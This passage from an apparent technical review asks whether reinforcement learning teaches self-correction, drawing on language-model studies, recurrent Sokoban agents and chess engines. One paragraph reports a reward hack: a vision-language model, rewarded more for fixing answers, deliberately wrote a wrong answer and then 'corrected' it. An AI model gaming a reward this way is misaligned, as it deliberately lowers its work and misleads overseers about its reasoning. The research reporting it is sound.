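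If a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain, the model learns to go forward at nearly every step, and the time this takes grows as $n^2$. The proof also excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, but in experiments the result held without this restriction. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

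This is because a long walk will almost certainly include a jump, after which the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. With a 5% chance of jumping at each step, a 10-step walk has no jumps 60% of the time, but a 100-step walk has none only 0.6% of the time. On long problems the reward is therefore almost random and gives hardly any information about whether a particular step was good.

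Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on arithmetic problems in which variables depend on one another. Trained only on the hardest level, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mix of all 15 levels raised this to 96.2%, and a mix of only the easiest ten levels still gave 91.6%. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

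In the chain task, training eliminates backward steps. The input contains the whole map, so the model can learn the direct route, which makes backward steps wasteful. Training leads to this route even though a model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain could earn nearly the full reward. An outcome reward can therefore encourage or discourage going back, depending largely on whether the model can learn to be right the first time.

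### When a good first answer is easier to learn

Language models can often learn to answer correctly the first time, which was an obstacle to early attempts to train self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on competition mathematics. The model answered a problem, was asked to correct any errors without being told whether its answer was right, and answered again. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

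When Kumar and colleagues tried to teach a model to correct itself by rewarding its second answer, both answers improved together, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by improving a poor first answer or by giving a good first answer and repeating it. A large model can learn good first answers to the problems it trains on. On new problems its first answers will be wrong more often, and only improving them will help.

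This result comes close to refuting the claim that reinforcement learning is sufficient for self-correction. The reward covered the second answer and revising would have helped on new problems, but the model learned to repeat its first answer. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that revising did not increase the reward on the training problems, because a good first answer led to just as much. However, the claim then depends on whether revising would increase the reward in training, which is hard to check beforehand.

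Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages designed to stop the model from settling on repetition. In the first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, and a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The first answers therefore go on containing errors, and the model has to improve its second answers to earn more. In the second stage both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

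$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha = 2$, correcting a wrong answer earns a total reward of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, being right twice earns 2, being wrong twice earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Without the bonus, correcting a wrong answer and changing a right answer to a wrong one would both earn 1.

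After this training, 60.0% of first answers and 64.4% of second answers were correct. A second attempt now raised accuracy by 4.4 points, where it had previously lowered it by 11.2. Most of that change came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it did on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, SCoRe increased fixes more. It raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain from a second attempt from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mainly because the model fixed wrong answers on 15.2% of problems, up from 7.9%.

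Kumar and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On mathematics, a second attempt still raised accuracy by 2.2 points without the first stage and by 2.6 points without the bonus, so neither part was essential. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers gave the highest accuracy on the first attempt, 61.8%, but a second attempt lowered it to 59.4%.

Training on single answers can also make models less likely to change an answer. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured how many different answers models gave over repeated attempts. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training with a variant of GRPO cut the share of distinct answers from 38.0% to 15.4%. In a model with 32 billion parameters, trained with another method, the share fell from 78.0% to 65.7%. On nearly 70% of the questions that a trained model got wrong five times in a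 row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

### When corrections are too rare to reinforce

Even a reward that favours correction can reinforce it only if the model sometimes corrects itself successfully. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether GRPO would improve three models' mathematical reasoning in Korean. After training, they gave each model 100 school problems and 100 competition problems that it had originally got wrong, together with its wrong solutions. Llama 3.1 8B corrected its solutions to 4% of the school problems and 6% of the competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 7% and 10%, and Qwen3-8B corrected 2% and 29%.

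The models could correct some errors. Before reinforcement learning, Llama reached the right answer in 67.8% of cases in English and 34.7% in Korean when explicitly told to correct a wrong solution. Part of the gap seems to come from how the model processes Korean. Switching off 100 early-layer neurons that are especially important for Korean input cut the Korean figure to 8.8%, while switching off random neurons hardly changed it.

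Kim and colleagues then tuned about 100 such neurons on worked corrections that began in English, mixed the two languages, and ended in Korean, and applied the same reinforcement learning again. Llama now corrected itself on 60% of the school problems and 71% of the competition problems, and Qwen2.5-7B on 53% and 70%. The reward had not changed, so the difference came from the prior. But the tuning data consisted of self-corrections, so better processing of Korean may not fully explain the difference.

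Qwen3-8B rose to 68% on the competition problems but only to 4% on the school problems. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could already solve most school problems without correcting anything. This explanation is plausible for the full test set, but less so for the 100 problems used here, because the model had initially failed them.

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found even fewer corrections in models that answer questions about images. They added "Wait" to answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and let it continue. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 0.3% of questions, and a right answer to a wrong one on 0.2%. At the 0.3% rate, only about one in 40 groups of eight answers would contain a successful correction. Successful corrections stayed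 below 1% even after reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged self-correction.

Changing the reward did not solve the problem. When the reward depended only on the final answer, accuracy before and after the correction marker stayed nearly identical throughout training, much as in Kumar and colleagues' plain two-turn experiment. Ding and colleagues then tried a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for being right both times. After about 200 steps, the model began to exploit the difference. It worked out the correct answer, wrote down a wrong one, and then "corrected" it. SCoRe's bonus creates a similar incentive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 1, which may be one reason its restrictions on the first answer matter.

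Octopus, a method from Ding and colleagues, creates the missing examples. The model writes eight responses to each question, each with a first answer, a correction marker and a second answer. Octopus combines every first answer with every second answer to make 64 pairs. If four of the first answers are wrong and four of the second answers are right, 16 of the pairs go from wrong to right, even if none of the original responses did. Octopus then adds a balanced selection of these pairs, bringing the total for each question to 16 responses.

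The training then separates correcting from answering. In the first stage, the reward applies only to the second answer, so it cannot reinforce a deliberately wrong first one. In the second stage, the reward also applies to the first answer, but only when both answers are right or both are wrong. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses a similar sequence to train a model to write code that reproduces a chart. It begins by sampling several revisions of the same first attempt, so any difference in reward must come from the revision, and later trains both attempts together.

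Octopus averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method tested. It averaged 67.4% without the recombined pairs and 68.6% with randomly chosen pairs, so most of the benefit came from selecting useful corrections and balancing them against failures rather than from having more data. Before reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 two-answer responses, with second answers from a larger model that had access to the correct solutions. This taught the model the format but hardly any correction, since its second answers were no more accurate than its first when reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward began.

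## Plan revision in recurrent agents trained from scratch

The language models discussed so far could already write corrections before reinforcement learning began, even if they rarely did. The recurrent Sokoban agent was trained from scratch, without this ability or a hand-written search algorithm. If it learned to drop bad plans, that behavior came from its architecture, from training on the reward, or from both. This makes the agent the strongest case for the claim that reinforcement learning produces self-correction in any architecture.

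### Why Sokoban rewards a change of plan

A box in a corner can never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If the corner is not a target, the level is lost, although the agent may keep moving until time runs out. A less obvious mistake is pushing a box onto the nearest target, which gives an immediate reward of 1 but may block the only corridor to another box. An agent that always takes the nearest reward will lose some levels that it could have solved. The agent can freely abandon a plan but cannot undo a bad push, so it benefits most from finding its mistakes before it moves.

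The DRC's internal state has the same layout as the board. Each of its three recurrent layers holds 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small set of weights (a kernel) for every square. Most information therefore travels one square per update. DRC(3,3) denotes a network with three layers and three ticks per move, so it makes nine layer updates before each action.

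This design also avoids the problem of behaviours too rare to reinforce. The agent never has to sample a revision, because the DRC's plan is not an action. After each move, the policy gradient runs back through the ticks and adjusts the weights that produced the move, including those that shaped the plan. Training can therefore gradually improve how the agent forms plans, even if the agent has never replaced one plan with another.

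### Extra thinking time and pacing

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, looked for planning in the agent's behaviour rather than its activations. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra thinking time. DRC(3,3) did well on all three. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5% fewer new levels than training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) solved 33.5% fewer.

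The thinking-time test is the most relevant to plan revision. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more computation but no new information, since the board did not change. On medium-difficulty levels, DRC agents solved about 5% more. An ordinary recurrent network without a grid-shaped state gained nothing. The medium levels are demanding because Guez and colleagues kept only those that a DRC(1,1) agent failed ten times with its memory wiped after every move.

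Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for two billion steps and examined what the extra time does. Six steps of standing still raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with these extra steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. But the success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 extra steps, and the agent solved one level with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more.

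The agent also sometimes walked in a small loop without touching a box. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post announcing the replication, describes this as a likely way to get more computation. Each step in this version of the game subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 3%. If an agent expects a discounted reward of 5 from acting at once, a two-step pause is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward afterwards to more than about 5.5. An agent with a poor plan may gain that much, unlike Hanna and Corrado's ideal policy.

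Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five steps. To test whether the agent used them to plan, they trained a probe to read its planned box pushes and scored the plans with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of real pushes that the probe predicts. On hard levels, F1 was 51.1% at the start of a loop and 68.1% at matching moments in other games. It then rose by 0.96 points per step inside loops and 0.60 points outside. Weak plans have more room to improve, so these figures alone do not show that the loops serve a purpose.

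Three further experiments add to the evidence that most loops give the agent time to plan, though some are probably accidents. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced individual loops with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Finally, they trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these agents stood still, while the total time they spent on pauses and loops stayed roughly constant.

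The reward can evidently encourage both of Hanna and Corrado's kinds of thinking in one agent. Pacing is an action the agent chooses, while the ticks are computation inside its policy. But an agent that pauses may only be completing an unfinished plan, so evidence of plan revision must come from its activations or from a change in its planned actions.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Besides the probe for box pushes, Bush and colleagues trained one that predicts whether the agent will step onto each square again and, if so, from which direction. For each square, both probes predict up, down, left, right or never. Together, the predictions for all the squares show the path the agent intends to walk and the route along which it intends to push each box.

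The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. A probe given only the 32 activations at one square did almost as well as one also given those at the eight neighbouring squares, so each part of the plan is stored at the matching place in the grid. The plan improved in all three layers during the 15 extra ticks.

The clearest examples of revision come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make plans easy to see. In one, the agent first plans to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, so this plan cannot solve the level. Over the next few ticks, a longer, workable route replaces the first one. In other examples, the agent plans to send two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. Bush and colleagues show five examples of each kind but do not count how often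 they occur in ordinary play.

Bush and colleagues also changed the board in the middle of a level. In five examples, they added a wall across a planned route, and each time the agent found another. In five more, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three and kept its old plan in two. Removing a wall left the old route usable, so these results fit an agent that always reacts when a route fails but only sometimes when a better one appears. Ten hand-picked examples are too few to establish that pattern.

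A larger experiment comes closer to counting revisions. In 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but it solved the vast majority when it stood still for a few steps. In a similar set, the agent needed more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps for ten squares, and three for 14.

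In examples from the longest corridors, the probe first shows the agent planning the fatal push. A path then grows backwards from the far end, and when it reaches the entrance, the agent plans to move the first box out of the way. The levels that the agent solved only after standing still are good evidence of plan revision, because extra computation changed its first push from a losing one to a safe one. However, the agent did not pause long enough by itself, so it failed all 200 levels when the experimenters did not make it stand still.

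The steering experiments test whether the agent acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with two routes for a box and 200 with two routes for the agent itself. At each step, they added the probe's "never" vector along the short route, and added a direction vector at the start of the long one until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

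| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the random ones in every layer, but only modestly better for boxes in the first layer. Results also varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for the agent's path, so some random vectors must also have made the agent leave the short route.

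Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on 24,000 cases from the standard hard levels. It changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three alternative directions. It sometimes failed because the agent would not make a push that would obviously trap the box. If the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This may be self-correction, but the researchers had changed only part of the plan, so the agent may instead have been returning to an earlier route still present elsewhere in its activations.

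Attempts to rediscover these results suggest that plan revision is harder to find than the plan itself. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether networks of this kind plan, without showing them the original paper. The team recovered an average of 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. It did best on findings that probes can reveal and less well on those from interventions or about how plans form and change, and it did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The replication is not fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original study and the language models may have seen it in pretraining.

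### How the network abandons a blocked route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the planning process in a DRC(3,3) network to particular weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many represent movement in a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The 59 channels that hold the plan, which they called path channels, can be read directly, without a probe.

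To check that the plan depends on the path channels, the researchers erased the memory these channels carry from one move to the next, while leaving the network able to compute new values from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels erased.

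The network builds a plan from both ends, starting by marking squares next to the boxes and targets. Kernels then extend these marks into paths one square at a time, forwards from each box along possible pushes and backwards from each target towards squares a box could come from. Straight extensions have more weight than turns, so the network usually extends paths straight before turning. When a path from a box meets one from a target, they form a complete route.

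Walls stop the chains by producing negative values. The value $h$ of a channel at a square is

$$h = o \cdot \tanh(c)$$

where $c$ is the layer's stored value at that square and $o$ is an output gate, which controls how much of it the rest of the network receives. In this design the gate ranges from −1 to 1, and at a wall it can become strongly negative and reverse the sign of $h$. In a standard network of this type the gate stays between 0 and 1, so the designers' choice made this particular signal possible, although training might have found another.

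The kernels that extend a promising path also spread negative values along it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a square on a planned route receives +0.6 from one neighbour and −0.9 from another, where the route hits a wall. The total is −0.3, so the square itself can turn negative and weaken the next one. The failure can spread along the path in this way until it reaches a point where the network had an alternative.

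At that point, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one direction. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so a slightly stronger one soon suppresses the rest. Only the channels for the near future do this. Others store later pushes, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process through a level on a 20-by-20 board, with three important squares that are labelled A, B and C here:

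1. A chain grows backwards from the target and reaches A, where it can continue upwards or turn. The straight option is stronger and suppresses the turn.
2. The chain goes up to B, meets a wall, turns, and continues until it meets another wall at C.
3. The output gate becomes strongly negative at C, and so does the value of the path channel there.
4. The negative value spreads back from C towards B and weakens the path that led up from A.
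5. The turn at A is no longer suppressed. A new chain grows from it, meets the chain coming from the box, and completes a route that works.

To test this explanation, the researchers forced the values at the walls near C to be positive. The network then kept the first path and planned to push the box through the wall. Without this change, the network shows all three parts of self-correction. It detects the problem through the negative value at the wall, abandons the plan as that value spreads along the path, and can replace it once the suppressed direction at A is released. This is also backtracking, although the network writes nothing down and makes no move.

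Taufeeque and colleagues then searched 512 levels for similar events, selecting moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is not surprising, because the winner-takes-all competition also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

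This is the best quantitative evidence that the network drops parts of a plan because they run into obstacles. It does not show how much the agent's success depends on this, because the researchers selected cases in which a path had already weakened next to a negative value. It also explains blocked routes better than subtler errors, such as a box that blocks a corridor the agent will need later.

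The network sometimes drops a route that has nothing wrong with it, which is a change of plan but not self-correction. In one experiment, the researchers gave it two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven, with two squares left to fill in on each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one had a stronger signal and the network discarded the shorter one. In a level from the 2024 paper, an agent with two equally good paths took three steps along one, turned back and took the other, which only wasted time.

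The two papers also differ on whether the network searches in the usual sense, by comparing the values of several plans. In 2024 the team found no sign that it did, though with low confidence. A probe for the value of individual plans found nothing clear, and the agent did not need more thinking time on levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. The later paper shows competing routes side by side and suggests that a path's strength works partly like an estimate of its value. The network could revise its plan in either case, because it can drop a blocked route without comparing scores for complete plans.

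Taufeeque and colleagues found the main components, path channels and extension kernels, in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights. Most of the networks also had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. They report the test of abandoned paths only for the original network, so the evidence that these components recur across training runs is stronger than the evidence that every network backtracks in the same way.

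### When these abilities appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million moves during the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when it first stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together. The agent benefited reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans fairly well, and its ability to improve a plan during that time emerged at a similar point. Many things improve together early in training, so the correlation alone does not show that one depends on the other. The interventions on the finished agent are better evidence that the plans matter.

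The winner-takes-all mechanism has its own curve. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves and to those of other directions, and combined the two averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

A score of +1 means that each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. The score was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The formula makes the change look more sudden than it was, because any positive "self" and negative "cross" give exactly +1, however small they are. The underlying weights started near zero and kept growing long after the score reached +1.

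Reinforcement learning built the parts of a system for revising plans, rather than amplifying a system that already worked. Before training, the network's connections had, if anything, the opposite pattern. However, these curves do not track revision itself. A better test would count how often the agent replaces a failed route at each stage of training.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of extra time by comparing success after eight steps of standing still with success after none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it grew until about 200 million and then stabilised, but on medium levels it slowly declined.

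A smaller benefit does not necessarily mean that the agent revises less. The team suggests that the agent gets better at deciding when to pause on medium levels, so a forced pause adds little. The agent may also form good plans more quickly and so need less revision, as in the earlier tasks where a model could learn to be right the first time. The curve is consistent with either explanation.

### How much depends on the architecture

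Guez and colleagues trained several other networks on the same levels. The table shows how many of the easier test levels each could solve.

| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, three ticks per move | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
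| I2A | Built-in simulation of future moves | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built-in search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Built-in calculation of route values | 12% | 56% |

Designs with built-in planning had no advantage, although the original I2A paper reported 90% with a different training procedure. This supports the view that the DRC learned to plan rather than getting the ability from a structure made for planning. But the LSTM's poor result shows that a reward, a memory and several ticks are not enough for good play. The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, because a kernel that learns to extend a path across one square can do the same everywhere on the grid, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

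The LSTM is not a decisive counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning is sufficient for self-correction. It did not train well, and because it gains nothing from standing still, it might revise its plans in a way that this test cannot detect. The ResNet is harder to reconcile with the claim because it plays well. It is also a convolutional network, but it has no memory and computes a new plan from the board before every move.

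Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box pushes from their ResNet with an F1 score of 84.5%, and Bush and colleagues also found evidence that a ResNet plans. The plan became more accurate through the early and middle layers but did not improve from one move to the next. With this architecture, the agent therefore cannot keep a plan, find a fault in it and change it later, however much reward it receives. It might still switch routes between layers, but the average accuracy for each layer would not show this.

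Other versions of the DRC show that its exact number of layers and ticks matters less. Standing still also helps DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, and removes about 60% of its early loops. But DRC(1,1) is worse at planning far ahead, and the extra time doesn't help it solve levels with longer solutions. Guez and colleagues found that DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, learned more slowly at first but eventually did better on medium levels (94% versus 91.5%). Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in both. All these networks carry their state from one move to the next, so they can keep working on a plan without several ticks per move.

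The detailed account of abandoned routes comes only from Sokoban, and the evidence from other games is thinner. DRC(3,3) also did well in Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning there. They found these signs with probes and did not trace how a plan changes. Mini PacMan is also played on a grid, so the results do not show whether the same reward-driven process would work in a task without one.

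Some other agents also learn to plan by reinforcement learning, but their designers built in the ability to simulate moves. Stephen Chung and colleagues developed Thinker, which has a learned model of its environment and special actions for trying out moves in that model before making a real one. The agent learns which possibilities to explore. A recurrent network that Kristopher Jensen and colleagues described in 2024 can pause to simulate a sequence of moves drawn from its own policy. It learns when the pause is worth the time, and its simulated routes resemble hippocampal replay, in which a rodent's brain cells fire in sequences that represent paths through a maze. Both agents learned to use simulated moves to change what they would do next.

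## Chess engines: revision written into the search and look-ahead learned by the network

The Sokoban agent had no search program, so anything that revised its plans had to develop in its weights. In an engine such as AlphaZero or Leela Chess Zero, a change in the chosen move can come from the hand-written search or from the neural network that the search runs on each position. The search would change its choices even if the network had learned nothing. It is much less clear whether the network has learned to revise anything by itself.

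### How the search changes its choice

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible positions, starting from the one on the board. In each round, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once and produces two outputs. Its policy head gives each legal move a prior probability, and its value head estimates how the game will end. The search passes this estimate back up the path and averages it into the value of each move along the way, reversing the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

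A fixed formula decides which way to go down the tree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives Leela's version, which follows AlphaZero's. At each position, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average value of the positions evaluated below the move so far, $P_a$ is the move's prior, $N_a$ is its number of visits, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The second term is an exploration bonus weighted by $c$. The bonus is large for moves to which the network gives a high prior, shrinks each time the search visits the move, and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The search therefore visits high-prior moves early, but keeps visiting them often only if their results are good.

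In an invented example, a player can choose between a capture with a prior of 0.8 and a quiet move with a prior of 0.2. Values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and $c$ is 1. The first four visits to the capture return +0.5. The search then finds a strong reply by the opponent, and every later visit to the capture returns −0.5. The quiet move returns +0.3 on every visit, and its value counts as 0 until the first one.

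| Visits so far | Capture: visits | Capture: average value | Capture: score | Quiet move: visits | Quiet move: average value | Quiet move: score | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | +0.50 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Capture |
| 6 | 6 | +0.17 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | Quiet move |
| 17 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 9 | +0.30 | 0.38 | Quiet move |

The engine plays the most visited move, so it would play the capture if it had to move after 15 visits and the quiet move after 17. After 100 visits, the capture has 14 and the quiet move 86. One line of arithmetic that engineers wrote makes the engine detect a problem with its choice and replace it.

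Classical chess engines can also revise their choice of move without a neural network, reward or training. They examine every line to a depth of one move, then two, then three, and note the best first move at each depth. If a queen can take a pawn, the capture may look best at depth one. At depth two the engine finds that the opponent can then take the queen, and it switches to a different move. From 2008 until 2020, Stockfish, the best-known engine of this type, evaluated positions with a handwritten formula.

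Learning improves the evaluations that guide the search. According to *Learning to Play*, handwritten knowledge worked well for chess, but nobody found successful heuristics for Go, so Go programs had to learn from recorded games or self-play. A good network makes each evaluation more useful. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish at chess, although it examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

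*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also measures how well the search corrects the network. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's first choice is wrong and 23,601 in which it is right, and ran the full engine on them with different limits on the size of its search. With a limit of one node, the engine plays the network's first choice.

| Search limit (nodes) | Solved when the network is wrong | Solved when the network is right |
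|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 99.98% |
| 128 | 92.0% | over 99.99% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 100% |

With only eight nodes, the search corrects more than half of the wrong choices and replaces about one right choice in 5,000 with a wrong one. Both rates are far better than those of the language models that reviewed their own answers, but the puzzles suit the search. Each has a single clearly winning move, and the researchers kept only wrong choices where the network would play the rest of the winning line well. Once the search tries the right first move, it therefore has a good chance of finding that the move wins.

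### How the reward reaches the network

Leela's value head learns to predict the final result of the game, so the reward trains it directly. The policy head learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Its training minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is move $a$'s share of the search visits and $p(a)$ is the probability the network gives it. In the invented example, the network gave the capture 0.80 and the quiet move 0.20, while the targets from the search are 0.14 and 0.86. The loss is about 1.42, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.41 when the network's probabilities match the targets.

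The result of the game does not appear in this formula. If the player chooses the quiet move and then loses, the policy head still learns to prefer that move. A policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE would usually make the move less likely after a loss. In Leela, the reward affects the policy indirectly. Game results train the value head, the values guide the search, and the search's visits train the policy head. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate a search that already revises its choices.

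Reward had an even less direct effect on the network used in most of the research described here. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* explains in an appendix that the network's developers trained it by supervised learning on searches by an earlier model, not on games it had played itself. Reinforcement learning produced that earlier model and its games, which this network learned to copy.

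The target also omits the search's switch from the capture to the quiet move. It records that the capture received 14 visits and the quiet move 86, but not that the capture was ahead for the first 15 visits. Training therefore never gives the policy head an example of revision. It pushes the network to predict the final visit distribution immediately, much as some of the tasks that a model could learn to get right the first time discouraged going back. If the network revises anything internally, it does so only because revising helps it predict that distribution.

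*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares this process with reinforcement learning on reasoning language models, where sampling several answers serves as the search. Leela's search can promote a move with a low prior, because finding a good value further down the tree raises the move's average and leads the search to visit it more often. Sampling has no such mechanism, so a correct solution turns up only as often as the model's prior allows.

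### Looking ahead in a single pass

Without its search, Leela's network still earns a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It could do this by applying rules of thumb to the current position or by looking ahead at later moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests which it does. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules might be enough for those, and then the ones that Leela's network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

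In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4, where the third move ends, to choose the first move.

To test this, the researchers used activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board.

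In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also identified which of the 61 less relevant squares had the largest effect. The average reduction for these squares was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

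They also found one route this information takes. An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. This link is one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. Setting it to zero cut the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

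Other heads seem to work out what a future move would do. Some follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square in the heads for the piece that would make that move. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. A probe could also read the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

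These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about the move it will make after its next one. But they come from hard puzzles that the network solved, most of which involve a sacrifice, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The researchers also followed only one line per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Looking ahead along one line is not in itself revision, because the network might find the winning line without ever having preferred another.

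*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to alternatives. Probes could read information about the fifth and seventh moves, but accuracy for the seventh was low, only somewhat better than with a random network. The seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, is therefore roughly the limit of the network's look-ahead. The head in layer 12 also mattered for these later moves. It responded to similar patterns of destination squares at different points in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Its importance varied greatly with the type of position, and it was most active when checkmate was near.

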